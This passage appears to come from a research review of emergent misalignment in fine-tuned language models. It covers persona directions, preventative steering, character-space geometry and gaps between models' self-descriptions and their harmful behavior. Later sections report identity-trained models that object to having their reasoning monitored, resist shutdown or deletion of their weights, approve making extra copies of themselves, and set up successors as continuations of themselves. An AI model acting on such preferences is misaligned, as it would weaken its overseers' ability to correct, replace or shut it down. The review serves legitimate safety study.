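The causal tests support this. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the insecure-code persona in the model trained on medical advice, the model's misalignment did not fall. A study of integration should therefore extract the misaligned direction from the model it tests.

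### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained only on bad financial advice could in principle learn to give bad advice about money and otherwise stay the same. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues compared this narrow solution with broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Drake and Eberstadt add that the broad solution has a lower training loss than the narrow one.

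One plausible reason is that the broad solution is simpler. A simple LoRA can make a model misaligned on every subject by adding one fixed vector to its activations. For the model to become misaligned only about money, it must also recognize when the subject is money and apply the change only then.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. This doesn't rule out a narrow solution, and full fine-tuning on insecure code seems to produce one.

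Drake and Eberstadt directly measured whether the persona helps with the training task. Before fine-tuning, moving the model toward the persona made insecure code easier to predict, with a loss slope of −0.52. Moving it in a random direction gave a slope of about zero. But moving it toward the persona also made secure code easier to predict, with a slope of −0.37, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on the code being insecure.

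They measured the slope again after full fine-tuning on four datasets to see how much the finished model still relied on the persona. They also had the training answers rated separately for harmfulness.

| Training data | Rated harmfulness (0–100) | Size of loss slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
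| Risky finance | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The slope ranks the four datasets in the right order, unlike the harmfulness ratings. With four datasets and one run of each, this is only a promising pattern.

An integrated trait should appear across many unrelated conversations. But a trait can also spread this widely because a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one, so breadth alone doesn't show that the trait is part of the model's identity.

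### When steering away backfires

When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned persona during training on bad medical advice, misalignment roughly doubled in all three training runs, from an average of 24.2% to 49.7%. Steering with a random direction instead gave misalignment of 15.5% to 19.4%.

The simplified calculation for preventative steering shows how this can happen. If researchers subtract ε instead of adding it, training raises the model's own level of the trait to t + ε, where t is the level that best fits the data. When the subtraction stops, the model has more of the trait than it would have learned without steering.

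Unlike subtraction, projection deletes whatever the model adds along the direction, so the model gains nothing by adding more. That may be why Nadaf's method prevented misalignment even on openly bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that working against the persona helps with insecure code but can backfire with openly harmful data. But the difference between subtraction and projection, which Nadaf emphasizes, may matter more than the type of data.

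They also steered a 7-billion-parameter model toward the persona while training it on code, but it did not become broadly misaligned. They take this as evidence that training must produce a more complex change than movement along one direction. But we would also expect this result from preventative steering.

### A cause of misbehavior and a part of the self

A direction can cause misbehavior without representing the model's identity. For example, several of the GPT-4o features that caused misalignment involve sarcasm. Adding sarcasm may lead an assistant to recommend something dangerous, and removing it may stop the harm, but sarcasm is a way of speaking that many characters share.

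Nadaf's extraction prompts describe "a writer", not the model. Nadaf interprets the subspace as a representation of a text's author, and suggests that bad training data changes the model's estimate of what kind of author it should be. This interpretation is close to the persona selection model. The subspace is also ambiguous in the same way as the pain direction, which might have represented the model or whoever was about to speak.

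Nadaf tested the author interpretation with insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. In 69% of question groups, the first training step on the insecure version shifted the model slightly more toward misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version did. But a first step on ordinary chat data shifted it even more. After training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational-code models 4.5% to 8.0%. The author's apparent intent therefore had a small effect on the first step, but no matching effect on the finished models' behavior.

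The removal experiment is more informative about the assistant. The model trained without the persona subspace still gave fluent, well-aligned answers, with an average coherence score of 96.3 out of 100. Its default behavior evidently didn't depend on the subspace, as researchers would expect if the misaligned persona is separate from the assistant. But this model had never been misaligned, and good answers don't establish that its self-representation was unchanged. If identity training later tied the persona to the assistant, removing the subspace might have a different effect.

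Researchers could test the author interpretation by adding the persona direction while the model writes the user's messages or a fictional character's lines. If those speakers became just as reckless as the assistant, the direction would be acting on any author the model writes as. If only the assistant changed, that would be better evidence that the direction is linked to the assistant, though not necessarily to a self that persists when the model plays someone else.

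## How the assistant moves relative to other characters after harmful fine-tuning

After harmful fine-tuning, a model's assistant may sit lower on the Assistant Axis because the assistant has changed, or because training has shifted every character's activations by the same amount. Researchers can tell these apart by mapping many characters before and after training. Two 2026 studies did this, but their results differ on whether the characters become harder to distinguish.

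### A shift that all characters share

One preliminary project, posted on the forum LessWrong in mid-2026, used existing misaligned models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. For each family, vectors for between 48 and 200 characters were extracted from both the original model and its fine-tuned versions. The two controls were a model that stayed aligned after narrow fine-tuning and a model that gave incoherent answers because of a mismatch in prompt format but wasn't misaligned.

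The forum post's experiment was meant to distinguish between two explanations. Fine-tuning might make every character behave worse, or it might make more situations bring out a bad character. The first was expected to appear as a shift common to all the characters, and the second as an additional shift of the default assistant.

In each fine-tuned model, the characters moved in a common direction. A single average vector accounted for most of their movement, and no character moved against it. If the characters had moved in independent random directions, the average would have accounted for only about 1%. But the characters in the aligned control also moved together, so a shared shift is a general effect of narrow fine-tuning and does not by itself indicate misalignment.

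Nghiem and colleagues found something similar when they compared datasets instead of characters. Across 48 training runs on four models, one axis explained 78.6% of the variation in their readings of seven traits. Movement along this axis mainly lowered the harmlessness and helpfulness readings and raised the power-seeking reading. Training on ordinary math problems moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. In Mistral and Qwen, the two datasets differed in direction as well as distance. How far a model moved did not always predict how often it gave misaligned answers. Two Llama models had moved about equally far along the axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

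The shared shift may still contribute to misbehavior. In the forum post's experiments, steering against it reduced misalignment across the Qwen family but not in Llama, where the shift differed from the direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. The post also examined steering vectors that other researchers had trained. Those trained to cause broad misalignment pointed partly along the shared shift, while those trained to cause misalignment on only one subject had almost no overlap with it.

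### The assistant's extra shift

To find out how much further the assistant moved than the rest, the forum authors calculated what they call role excess. For each character r, they took the change in its vector and projected it onto the original model's Assistant Axis a, which points from the average role-played character to the default assistant. They then subtracted the change of a typical character:

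change(r) = (p_after(r) − p_before(r)) · a

excess(r) = change(r) − median change over all characters

Here p(r) is the character's vector. A negative excess means the character moved further from the assistant end of the axis than most others. The table gives an invented example with five characters, whose median change is −2.

| Character | Position before | Position after | Change | Role excess |
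|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 10 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| Lawyer | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Teacher | 3 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Poet | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Ghost | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The forum post describes a negative excess as the assistant "detaching" from the other characters, which is slightly misleading. The assistant starts at one end of the axis, so moving further than the others can bring it closer to them. In the example, the assistant leaves its usual place, but its distance from the lawyer falls from 6 to 3, making it less distinctive along this axis.

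Within every family, models whose assistant had a more negative excess gave more misaligned answers, and the models that weren't misaligned had the least negative values. The result was nearly the same whether the model answered with no role or with the explicit role of an assistant (a correlation of 0.96 between the two). It also didn't depend much on the choice of characters. When the excess was recalculated 1,000 times with a random half of them, its relationship with misalignment kept the same sign 99.9% of the time.

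The small number of models is a more serious limitation. Each family has only three to five fine-tuned versions, and three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Only the Qwen family has enough versions for a significant result. None of the many geometric measurements tested at five depths in the network remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

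The correlation could also have a simpler cause, because role excess as defined above grows with the total amount of change. If every change in the table doubled, the assistant's excess would go from −3 to −6, but the pattern would be the same. Nghiem and colleagues found that dangerous training runs tend to move a model further than harmless ones, so a larger excess might partly reflect a larger overall shift. Dividing the assistant's excess by the median change would remove this effect, since the result is 1.5 both before and after the doubling.

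The training data may also contribute to the assistant's extra shift. In the standard datasets, the model answers as itself, without a role, so training changes the default assistant most directly. A request to answer as a ghost is probably less similar to that data than an ordinary question, and Li and colleagues found that harmful answers become rarer as prompts get further from the training data. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers that it gives in the role of a teacher. If the teacher then had the largest extra shift, that would suggest the assistant's extra shift is due more to the format of the data than to the assistant character itself.

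A third complication is that each model's character vectors come from its own answers, so both the text and the weights have changed. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, measured the effects of the two changes separately in a version of OLMo-3-7B trained to vary its approach to giving advice. When the original model read the new replies in place of its own, the reading on the Assistant Axis fell by only 0.06 standard deviations. When they kept the new replies fixed and had the trained model read them, it fell by 0.63. The replies were about as assistant-like as before, but the trained model represented them differently. If that can happen after harmless training on advice, part of the role excess may also be a change in representation with little effect on what the assistant writes.

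Some independent evidence suggests that harmful training moves the assistant more than harmless training does. Vetter and colleagues reported stronger role-play features and weaker assistant-identity features in models trained on harmful advice than in models trained on good advice about the same subjects, so these differences aren't just effects of fine-tuning. However, most of the 200 features with the largest increases or decreases had no apparent connection with alignment.

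### A moral questionnaire for a hundred characters

In the second study, Costa and Vicente test for persona-model collapse, the loss of a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Collapse differs from the persona selection model's explanation, in which training gives more weight to bad characters but leaves the characters intact. Costa and Vicente think both could happen together.

The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5, each in its original version and after training on insecure or secure code. Every version played 100 characters, including a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each character, it rated 30 statements about morality from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement is that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each character rated every statement ten times, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version.

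Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more polarized, but in GPT-4o, fine-tuning on secure code alone produced more than half of the increase in extreme ratings.

Costa and Vicente measured how much a model's ratings varied when it answered the same question repeatedly as the same character. They define robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of these ratings. Robustness fell by about 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Repeated ratings therefore varied about four times as much as in the original model after insecure code, and two and a half times as much after secure code. Training on any code accounted for much of the loss, and the harmful data added to it.

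In an earlier version of the paper, which Costa and Vicente presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, training on insecure code increased the differences between characters' average ratings by 55% on average, while training on secure code left them close to their original level. This result is harder to reconcile with collapse, because if a model were losing the ability to tell characters apart, we might expect their answers to become more alike. Costa and Vicente interpret the increase as a loss of control over how characters differ. It could also follow from the polarization, because characters who choose 0 or 5 differ more than characters who choose 2 or 3.

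The earlier version included DeepSeek-V3.1, but the current one excludes it from the main analysis. After training on either secure or insecure code, that model answered most ordinary questions with code, and its robustness fell by about 35%. Costa and Vicente conclude that fine-tuning in general had disrupted it. That is a reasonable ground for exclusion, but a similar concern applies to Qwen3-235B, which they kept. Its coherence score fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 45.6 after secure code and 51.2 after insecure code. GPT-4o is better evidence because it became much less consistent while its coherence stayed at 95.8.

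The questionnaire also gives some evidence about the assistant itself. When the models answered without playing a character, the original versions rated care and fairness higher than authority and purity. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rated all four highly. The change was weaker in Qwen3-235B, and Qwen3.5 still rated them differently. Costa and Vicente see this as collapse within the default assistant, but a general tendency to agree with statements would produce much the same ratings.

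### Counting the dimensions of character space

If characters blur together in a model's answers, their activations might also vary in fewer ways. Both studies measured this with the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe as a soft count of dimensions. Researchers first subtract the average from all the character vectors. They then find the variance λ along each principal component and calculate:

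participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

If the characters vary equally along four directions and along no others, the ratio is 4. If 97% of the variance lies along one direction and 1% along each of three others, the ratio is about 1.06.

Subtracting the average also removes any shift that all the characters share. The participation ratio therefore doesn't reflect the common movement in the forum study and changes only when characters move relative to one another. Costa and Vicente argue on this basis that a uniform shift toward a dark character can't explain their result.

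Costa and Vicente measured the participation ratio, the effective number of directions described earlier, for 1,000 characters. In the final layer of Qwen3-235B, it fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code and by about 7 percentage points less after training on secure code. Over all 94 layers, the difference between the two averaged only half a point.

The forum authors found the opposite. The participation ratio and two other measures of dimensionality rose in every fine-tuned model, including both controls.

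### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Forum study | Costa and Vicente |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 48 to 200 per family | 1,000 |
| Models | Several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma | Qwen3-235B |
| Activations | Average over the model's role-play answers | Last token of the prompt |
| Main layer | About 70% of the way through, for role excess | All 94, with the clearest effect in the last ones |
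| Controls | One aligned model and one incoherent model | The same model trained on secure code |
| Dimensionality | Higher in all fine-tuned models | Lower after insecure code, mainly near the output |

The token position may be the most important difference. At the end of a prompt, the model uses its final layer to predict the first token of the answer. A model that begins its answers similarly for every character will have similar activations there, even if it still distinguishes the characters in earlier layers. Vetter and colleagues found that the later layers they examined mostly reflected the structure of the output, while persona features were clearest in the middle layers. The fall in Qwen3-235B could therefore be another sign of more uniform answers rather than separate evidence that the characters have merged.

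Averaging over answers is also a problem if the fine-tuned model writes more erratic text, because random variation spreads across many directions and raises the participation ratio. This would explain why dimensionality rose even in the incoherent control. Costa and Vicente avoid this noise because both versions of their model read the same prompts.

The number of characters also matters. Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate is too low in small samples. For P characters and activations with Q entries, it is approximately:

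1 / estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

If the true value were 100 and each activation had 5,000 entries, the estimate would be about 32 with 48 characters and 89 with 1,000. If the true value then fell by 10%, the estimate would fall by 9% with 1,000 characters but only 3.5% with 48. A small sample can hide a real change, but it wouldn't turn a fall into a rise when researchers use the same characters before and after training. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimate and a way to remove noise by measuring everything twice.

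The results may conflict less than they appear to. The half-point average in Qwen3-235B is relative to training on secure code, not to the original model, so the middle layers could still show a rise after both kinds of training. There is little evidence on either side about the effect of harmful data in particular, which is what matters for misalignment, because Costa and Vicente trained one model on each dataset and the forum study has a single aligned control. Settling the question would require measuring the same models at both token positions, with several harmful and harmless training runs.

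In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped personality traits rather than characters, using psychological profiles such as the Big Five. They report that the geometry of these traits is "highly stable" between aligned models and their misaligned versions, and that directions extracted from an aligned model could still control misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. These results count against a general breakdown, but a model could preserve the relations between traits such as honesty and hostility while no longer correctly representing which character has which trait.

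### What the results would mean for integration

If harmful training moves every character equally, a misaligned trait isn't specifically tied to the assistant, even when the assistant misbehaves all the time, since the ghost and the teacher would have acquired it too. By the definitions used here, the trait would be separate because it doesn't depend on the default identity.

We would expect the assistant to shift more than other characters if it had integrated the trait, but also if another character had displaced it. Role excess can't distinguish these cases because it measures movement along only one axis. Comparing the new default character with the vectors of specific malicious and harmless characters would be more informative.

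The forum post also reports how often each character gave misaligned answers. The average across characters did not correlate significantly with the default assistant's misalignment. This might mean the misbehavior is specific to the default assistant, which would support integration. However, a sample this small could easily miss a correlation, and instructing the model to play a role may itself change its behavior.

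If character space really collapsed, integration would be harder to define. Distinguishing a misaligned assistant from a misaligned character that has replaced it assumes that the model still represents the two separately. If their representations have merged, neither description fits, and directions extracted from the original model may no longer represent the same things. Researchers can still test for the distinction if character space has stayed the same or expanded.

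The participation ratio is too coarse to show whether the assistant has moved closer to misaligned characters. In a set of 1,000 characters, the assistant could become indistinguishable from a villain and the ratio would barely change. A more direct test would track the distance between the assistant and a few misaligned characters through training, and compare it with the distances among harmless characters in the same model.

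## Harmful behaviour and the model's description of itself

A model can misbehave in every context and still describe itself as a safe assistant. Endorsement, the last of the four signs of integration, would then be missing even though the trait is active in the model's default character.

Early results suggested that a model's description of itself rarely conflicts with how harmfully it behaves. Vaugrante and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code and had the models rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. Across 15 models, including the originals and the re-aligned ones, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79.

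But the averages from the same experiment show that a model's harmfulness and its self-description can differ. After re-alignment, the trivia models still scored 0.43 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, yet they rated themselves at only 0.14. The misaligned code models were slightly less harmful, at 0.39, and rated themselves at 0.36. Re-alignment had lowered the trivia models' self-ratings more than their actual harmfulness.

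### Coherent and inverted self-descriptions

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) compared self-description with behavior across more kinds of harmful data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on six datasets, one of insecure code and five of bad advice about finance, extreme sports, medicine, law and security. Each model answered 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes, discrimination and dangerous advice. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and answers that scored 4 or 5 counted as harmful.

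To test self-description, the researchers showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems and asked which system it resembled more. A pair might describe one system that challenges harmful stereotypes and another that considers gender equality unnecessary.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, extreme sports, medicine | 96–100% | 87–93% |
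| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security | 0% | 97% |
| Law | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models coherent, because their self-descriptions match their behavior, and the other three inverted. The security model, one of the inverted three, gave harmful answers to more questions than any coherent model did, so the inverted pattern isn't limited to mildly misaligned models.

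The zeros exaggerate the difference between the groups. Each choice was the majority of ten answers, which can make a moderate preference look unanimous. On a self-rating scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted models averaged between 0.28 and 0.41, and the original Qwen averaged 0.04. Harmful training therefore changed their self-descriptions too, but not enough for them to choose the misaligned system.

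The same split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply. The finance, sports and medical versions chose the misaligned description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time, while the code, security and law versions chose it 1%, 10% and 14% of the time.

Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the data determines the pattern. It may depend on how researchers made the datasets rather than on their subjects. The three datasets that produced coherent models all come from Turner's team, while the other three come from two different papers. Rewriting the legal advice in the style of the financial advice, or the reverse, would help separate the effects of style and subject.

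The persona selection model explains the coherent group easily. If training on bad advice makes the assistant a malicious character, that character will also describe itself as malicious. The language model doesn't need access to its own internal states to do this, so its self-report may be accurate without being introspective. For the inverted group, Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the traits behind harmful behavior but not those behind self-description.

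A mismatch between self-description and behavior may also be normal. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared what models reported about themselves in one session with what they did in another. Only two of eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, showed a reliable link. Giving a model a persona in its prompt changed its self-reports but generally didn't restore the link. An inverted self-description may therefore reflect a gap that existed before the harmful training.

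### Which answer the models claim

In a second test, Weckauff and colleagues gave each model one of its own answers and an alternative, and prompted it to pick the one it was more likely to produce. The finance, sports and medical models picked their own harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but picked their own harmless answers no more often than chance. The insecure-code model picked 97% of its harmless answers and 14% of its harmful ones. The security and law models followed the same pattern.

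The models could produce these results without recognizing their own writing, although Weckauff and colleagues call this output recognition. The original Qwen wrote every alternative to be the opposite of the real answer, so each pair had one harmful and one harmless answer. A model that always picked the more harmful text would pick all its harmful answers as its own and none of its harmless ones. The test is therefore close to a repeat of the choice between two AI systems. It confirms the split in self-description but is weak evidence that any model can recognize its own writing.

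A third test found no difference between the groups. The models had to predict how harmful the judge would find their answers, before writing them or after seeing them again. All six models overestimated the harm in their harmless answers and underestimated it in their harmful ones. They made the same errors when rating other models' answers. Guessing near the middle of the scale would also produce these errors, so the low ratings for harmful answers are not clear evidence of a malicious character that considers harmful advice normal.

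### Answers to "Who are you?"

Other misaligned models don't describe themselves consistently. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked misaligned versions of GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B "Who are you?" 100 times each. They grouped the answers by similarity and checked whether they named the right model or developer. The original models' answers fell into one or two groups. Most of the misaligned models gave many different answers and often named neither the model nor the developer.

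GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception, and its answers stayed almost normal. When the researchers asked it to format its answer as a Python string, its identity became fragmented too. A model's self-description can therefore depend on context, as misbehavior does.

Tagade and colleagues also tested recognition with a fairer comparison, in which each model had to pick its own news summary over one by Claude. Accuracy fell to about chance in all but one of the misaligned models. They conclude that harmful training destabilizes the aligned character rather than replacing it with a coherent bad one. But they compared the misaligned models with the originals, so narrow fine-tuning in general may have caused some of the instability.

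Both studies trained Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical and financial advice, so the coherent group seems to contradict this conclusion, but the studies measured different things. A model can be unsure of its name and still reliably choose the misaligned description. If both results hold, a misaligned trait could be a stable part of how a model describes its values while the rest of its identity is unstable.

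Another experiment by Tagade and colleagues links identity to misalignment more directly. Qwen's default system prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, and fine-tuning software adds this prompt automatically. Removing the prompt during harmful training reduced misalignment on all three datasets, and by more than half for financial advice. Tagade and colleagues take this to mean that emergent misalignment occurs only when there is a coherent character to disrupt. If the tests still used the default prompt, a simpler explanation could be that the model learned the bad behavior in one context and was tested in another.

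### Separate directions for harm and self-description

In an appendix, Weckauff and colleagues looked for the coherent and inverted patterns in the six Qwen models' activations. They computed two directions for each model, at every eighth layer:

d_harm = h̄(harmful answers) − h̄(harmless answers)

d_self = h̄(rates itself misaligned) − h̄(rates itself aligned)

The first direction comes from answers to the harmfulness questions and the second from the self-ratings.

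The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero in every model and at every layer tested. Probes gave a similar result. A probe for harmful answers scored between 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and a probe for self-ratings scored above 0.9 from layer 8 on, but neither worked reliably on the other's task.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that this separation explains why behavior and self-description can disagree. The separation makes disagreement possible, but it can't explain why only three models disagree, because the directions were just as separate in the coherent models.

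Both the coherent and the inverted pattern are compatible with separate directions. As in the three-dimensional example, the cosine doesn't show how far fine-tuning moved a model along either direction. A coherent model may have moved along both, while an inverted model may have moved mainly along the harm direction.

Both directions contrast answers from the same fine-tuned model, so neither compares it with the original. To measure the shift from the original, researchers would have to ask both models the same questions about themselves and project the change onto d_self. The coherent models should show a larger shift than the inverted ones.

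The low cosine may also simply reflect the different kinds of text the two directions come from. The harmfulness answers are ordinary prose, while a self-rating may be a single label or number. In one format, the model rates itself by choosing which of two languages to answer in. The self-assessment direction may therefore partly represent the words of the rating rather than a belief about the model, which would also explain why the probe works so well in early layers. Ackerman and Panickssery removed such components when they looked for a self-recognition direction.

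The models don't fall into two clear groups when their directions are compared, either. The harm directions of the three coherent models had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another, but the medical model's direction was also similar to those of the law and security models (0.70 to 0.72). The self-assessment directions of the law and security models were very similar (0.89), while those of the finance and insecure-code models were not (0.13).

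Weckauff and colleagues did not steer or ablate either direction, so they have no causal evidence. A causal test could start by ablating the harm direction in the finance model. If this also made the model rate itself as aligned, its self-description would depend on the representation of harm despite the low cosine similarity between the two directions, since later layers can combine perpendicular directions. If the self-rating didn't change, harmful behaviour and self-description would probably have separate causes that the training data strengthened together.

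Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest causal evidence in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code, and it correctly described its code as insecure in 85% of answers. Adding one optimized vector to the activations, without changing the weights, raised the figure to 87%. A vector taken from the main change that fine-tuning made gave 76%. A single direction can therefore be enough to change how a model describes its behavior.

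Bozoukov and colleagues also trained the model to take financial risks and compared the vectors from the two tasks. The cosines ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and removing one task's direction barely affected the self-description for the other. This may explain how a model trained on insecure code can report writing insecure code while Weckauff's version describes itself as aligned. A model may have separate descriptions of what it does and no general one. But Bozoukov and colleagues scored only the self-descriptions, so their results don't show whether the same vector makes the model write insecure code.

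### Training on self-descriptions

If harmful training can change how a model describes itself, training on self-descriptions might also change its behavior. Tagade and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They had it write about itself, then trained the original GPT-4.1 on those texts. The new model became slightly more misaligned than the one that had written them, mostly in scenarios about disabling oversight or framing a colleague. Training on self-descriptions written by the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

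The cause may be subliminal learning rather than the content of the self-descriptions, a possibility Tagade and colleagues mention. In subliminal learning, models that start from the same weights can pass on traits through hidden patterns in seemingly unrelated text. Training a model from another family on the same texts would help separate the two explanations, because its weights would be different.

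In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), James Chua and colleagues trained models to describe themselves as conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), these models then objected to having their reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about being shut down and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training data, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effect was strongest in GPT-4.1 and weaker in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

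These preferences matter for safety, although they aren't the same as emergent misalignment. They show that identity training can affect a model's attitude to oversight even when the training data never mentions oversight.

Ishikawa and colleagues trained five small models with a reward for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness, then trained copies with the reward reversed as a control. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the reward from much of the general damage that fine-tuning does. The models with the positive reward were more resistant to leading questions but less truthful. Studies of identity training could use the same control.

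Weckauff and colleagues trained models on consciousness claims and harmful advice, in both orders. The consciousness claims came from 600 examples in Chua's dataset, in which the assistant claims consciousness and feelings while still calling itself an AI. The harmful advice covered finance, medicine and sports. Training on consciousness claims after the harmful advice reduced both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment. In the reverse order, the models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on harmful advice alone, but their behavior barely changed.

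In the first order, a model with a known misaligned trait then learns a new account of itself, which is close to the full test of integration. That training made the models less misaligned, which counts against the idea that identity training locks in whatever trait a model already has. But training a model to claim consciousness is only one narrow kind of identity training. Training on 600 examples in which the assistant denied consciousness reduced harmful answers by about as much, so the claim itself may not matter. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both datasets reinforce the ordinary assistant by presenting the speaker as an AI reflecting on its nature. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because a third dataset, about self-awareness, did not have the same effect.

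In the second order, researchers who measured only self-description could have concluded that the trait had become more central, although the models' behavior had barely changed.

### Five meanings of "I"

Claims about consciousness change how a model describes itself but don't specify what "I" refers to. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, to use different meanings of "I". In one version, "I" refers to the model's weights, and the model ends when they no longer exist anywhere. In the others, "I" refers to the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences.

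Each version learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs. The answers stated only what the model is, what counts as the same model and when it ends. Another language model checked every pair to exclude preferences, intentions, value judgments and claims about consciousness.

Hao and Ho then asked models to approve or reject proposals, each of which would end one of the five attributes but leave the model's usefulness unchanged. The table shows how often models rejected each proposal, averaged over the five model families.

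| Proposal | Original models | Models trained to identify with this attribute | Models trained on the other four meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights and delete the old ones | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| End the running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Retire the model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report that training raised rejection of the matching proposal by 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 percentage points over the original models. But in their per-model results, which the table averages, the changes are about +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points. The reported increases are closer to the gap between the last two columns.

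In the corrected numbers, what a model uses "I" to refer to still affects what it protects, but the effect partly differs from the one Hao and Ho describe. For goals and preferences, models that identified with the attribute were about as resistant to changing it after training as before, while models that identified with something else became less resistant.

The protection is also less specific than it appears in the table. Models that identified with their running process rejected replacing the goal 85% of the time, more often than the models that identified with the goal. The rates for the original gpt-oss are also uncertain because it often refused to choose. Its rate for the proposal to delete the weights is based on only 9 of 64 answers.

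In another test, models ranked their attributes for a new deployment that could keep only some of them. Models that identified with their weights ranked the exact weights first 90% of the time, compared with 5% for the original models. Models that identified with their preferences ranked those first only 5% of the time, compared with 2% for the original models.

Some of the five meanings allow a model to exist in several places at once, and Hao and Ho tested whether this changed how models treat copies. When asked about an identical deployment running elsewhere, the original models almost never described it as themselves. Models that identified with their weights, goal or preferences did so 70% to 83% of the time, and models that identified with one running process never did.

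Models that identified with their weights approved being shut down and replaced by an identical copy 74% of the time, but approved replacement by an unrelated model only 18% of the time. The original models approved these replacements 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. A model can therefore resist or accept the deletion of its weights depending on whether a copy remains.

Approval for making an extra copy with no practical benefit rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% in the four versions that can exist in several places. These figures are averages, and Gemma's approval fell instead, from 69% in the original model to at most 12% in its trained versions.

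The models also had to configure a successor. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train it as a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the original models. The scenario left this choice to the model, although Hao and Ho describe training a continuation as going against the operator's instructions.

All these results come from forced-choice questions, with one training run per version. They measure stated preferences, not what a model would do with real control over its weights. They are also purely behavioral, so they don't show whether training changed how the model represents itself more widely. A model that has learned the sentence "you end when your weights no longer exist" could give the same answers just by combining it with the ordinary assumption that things resist their own end.

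### What activations would have to show

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) subtracted average activations on denials of consciousness from those on claims of it, using Chua's dataset. When they added the resulting vector to three small chat models, the models' average rating of their own mind rose from 2.17 to 7.04 out of 10.

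But the vector also raised ratings for things other than the model itself, to 6.95 for chatbots, 6.82 for other technology, 6.99 for natural things and 7.54 for animals, while ratings for humans stayed at about 7. Every category ended near 7, so part of the vector's effect may be to make the models give high ratings whatever the question. Asking the steered models to rate physical properties, such as an object's durability, would test this.

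Kim and colleagues also compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction training. The average cosine between the consciousness direction and a direction for safe responses went from −0.07 to −0.17. The change is small, but studying integration requires the same comparison with a misaligned trait in place of consciousness. Their experiments covered beliefs and survey answers, not preferences about shutdown or monitoring, so they don't show whether the same vector drives the preferences that Chua and colleagues found.

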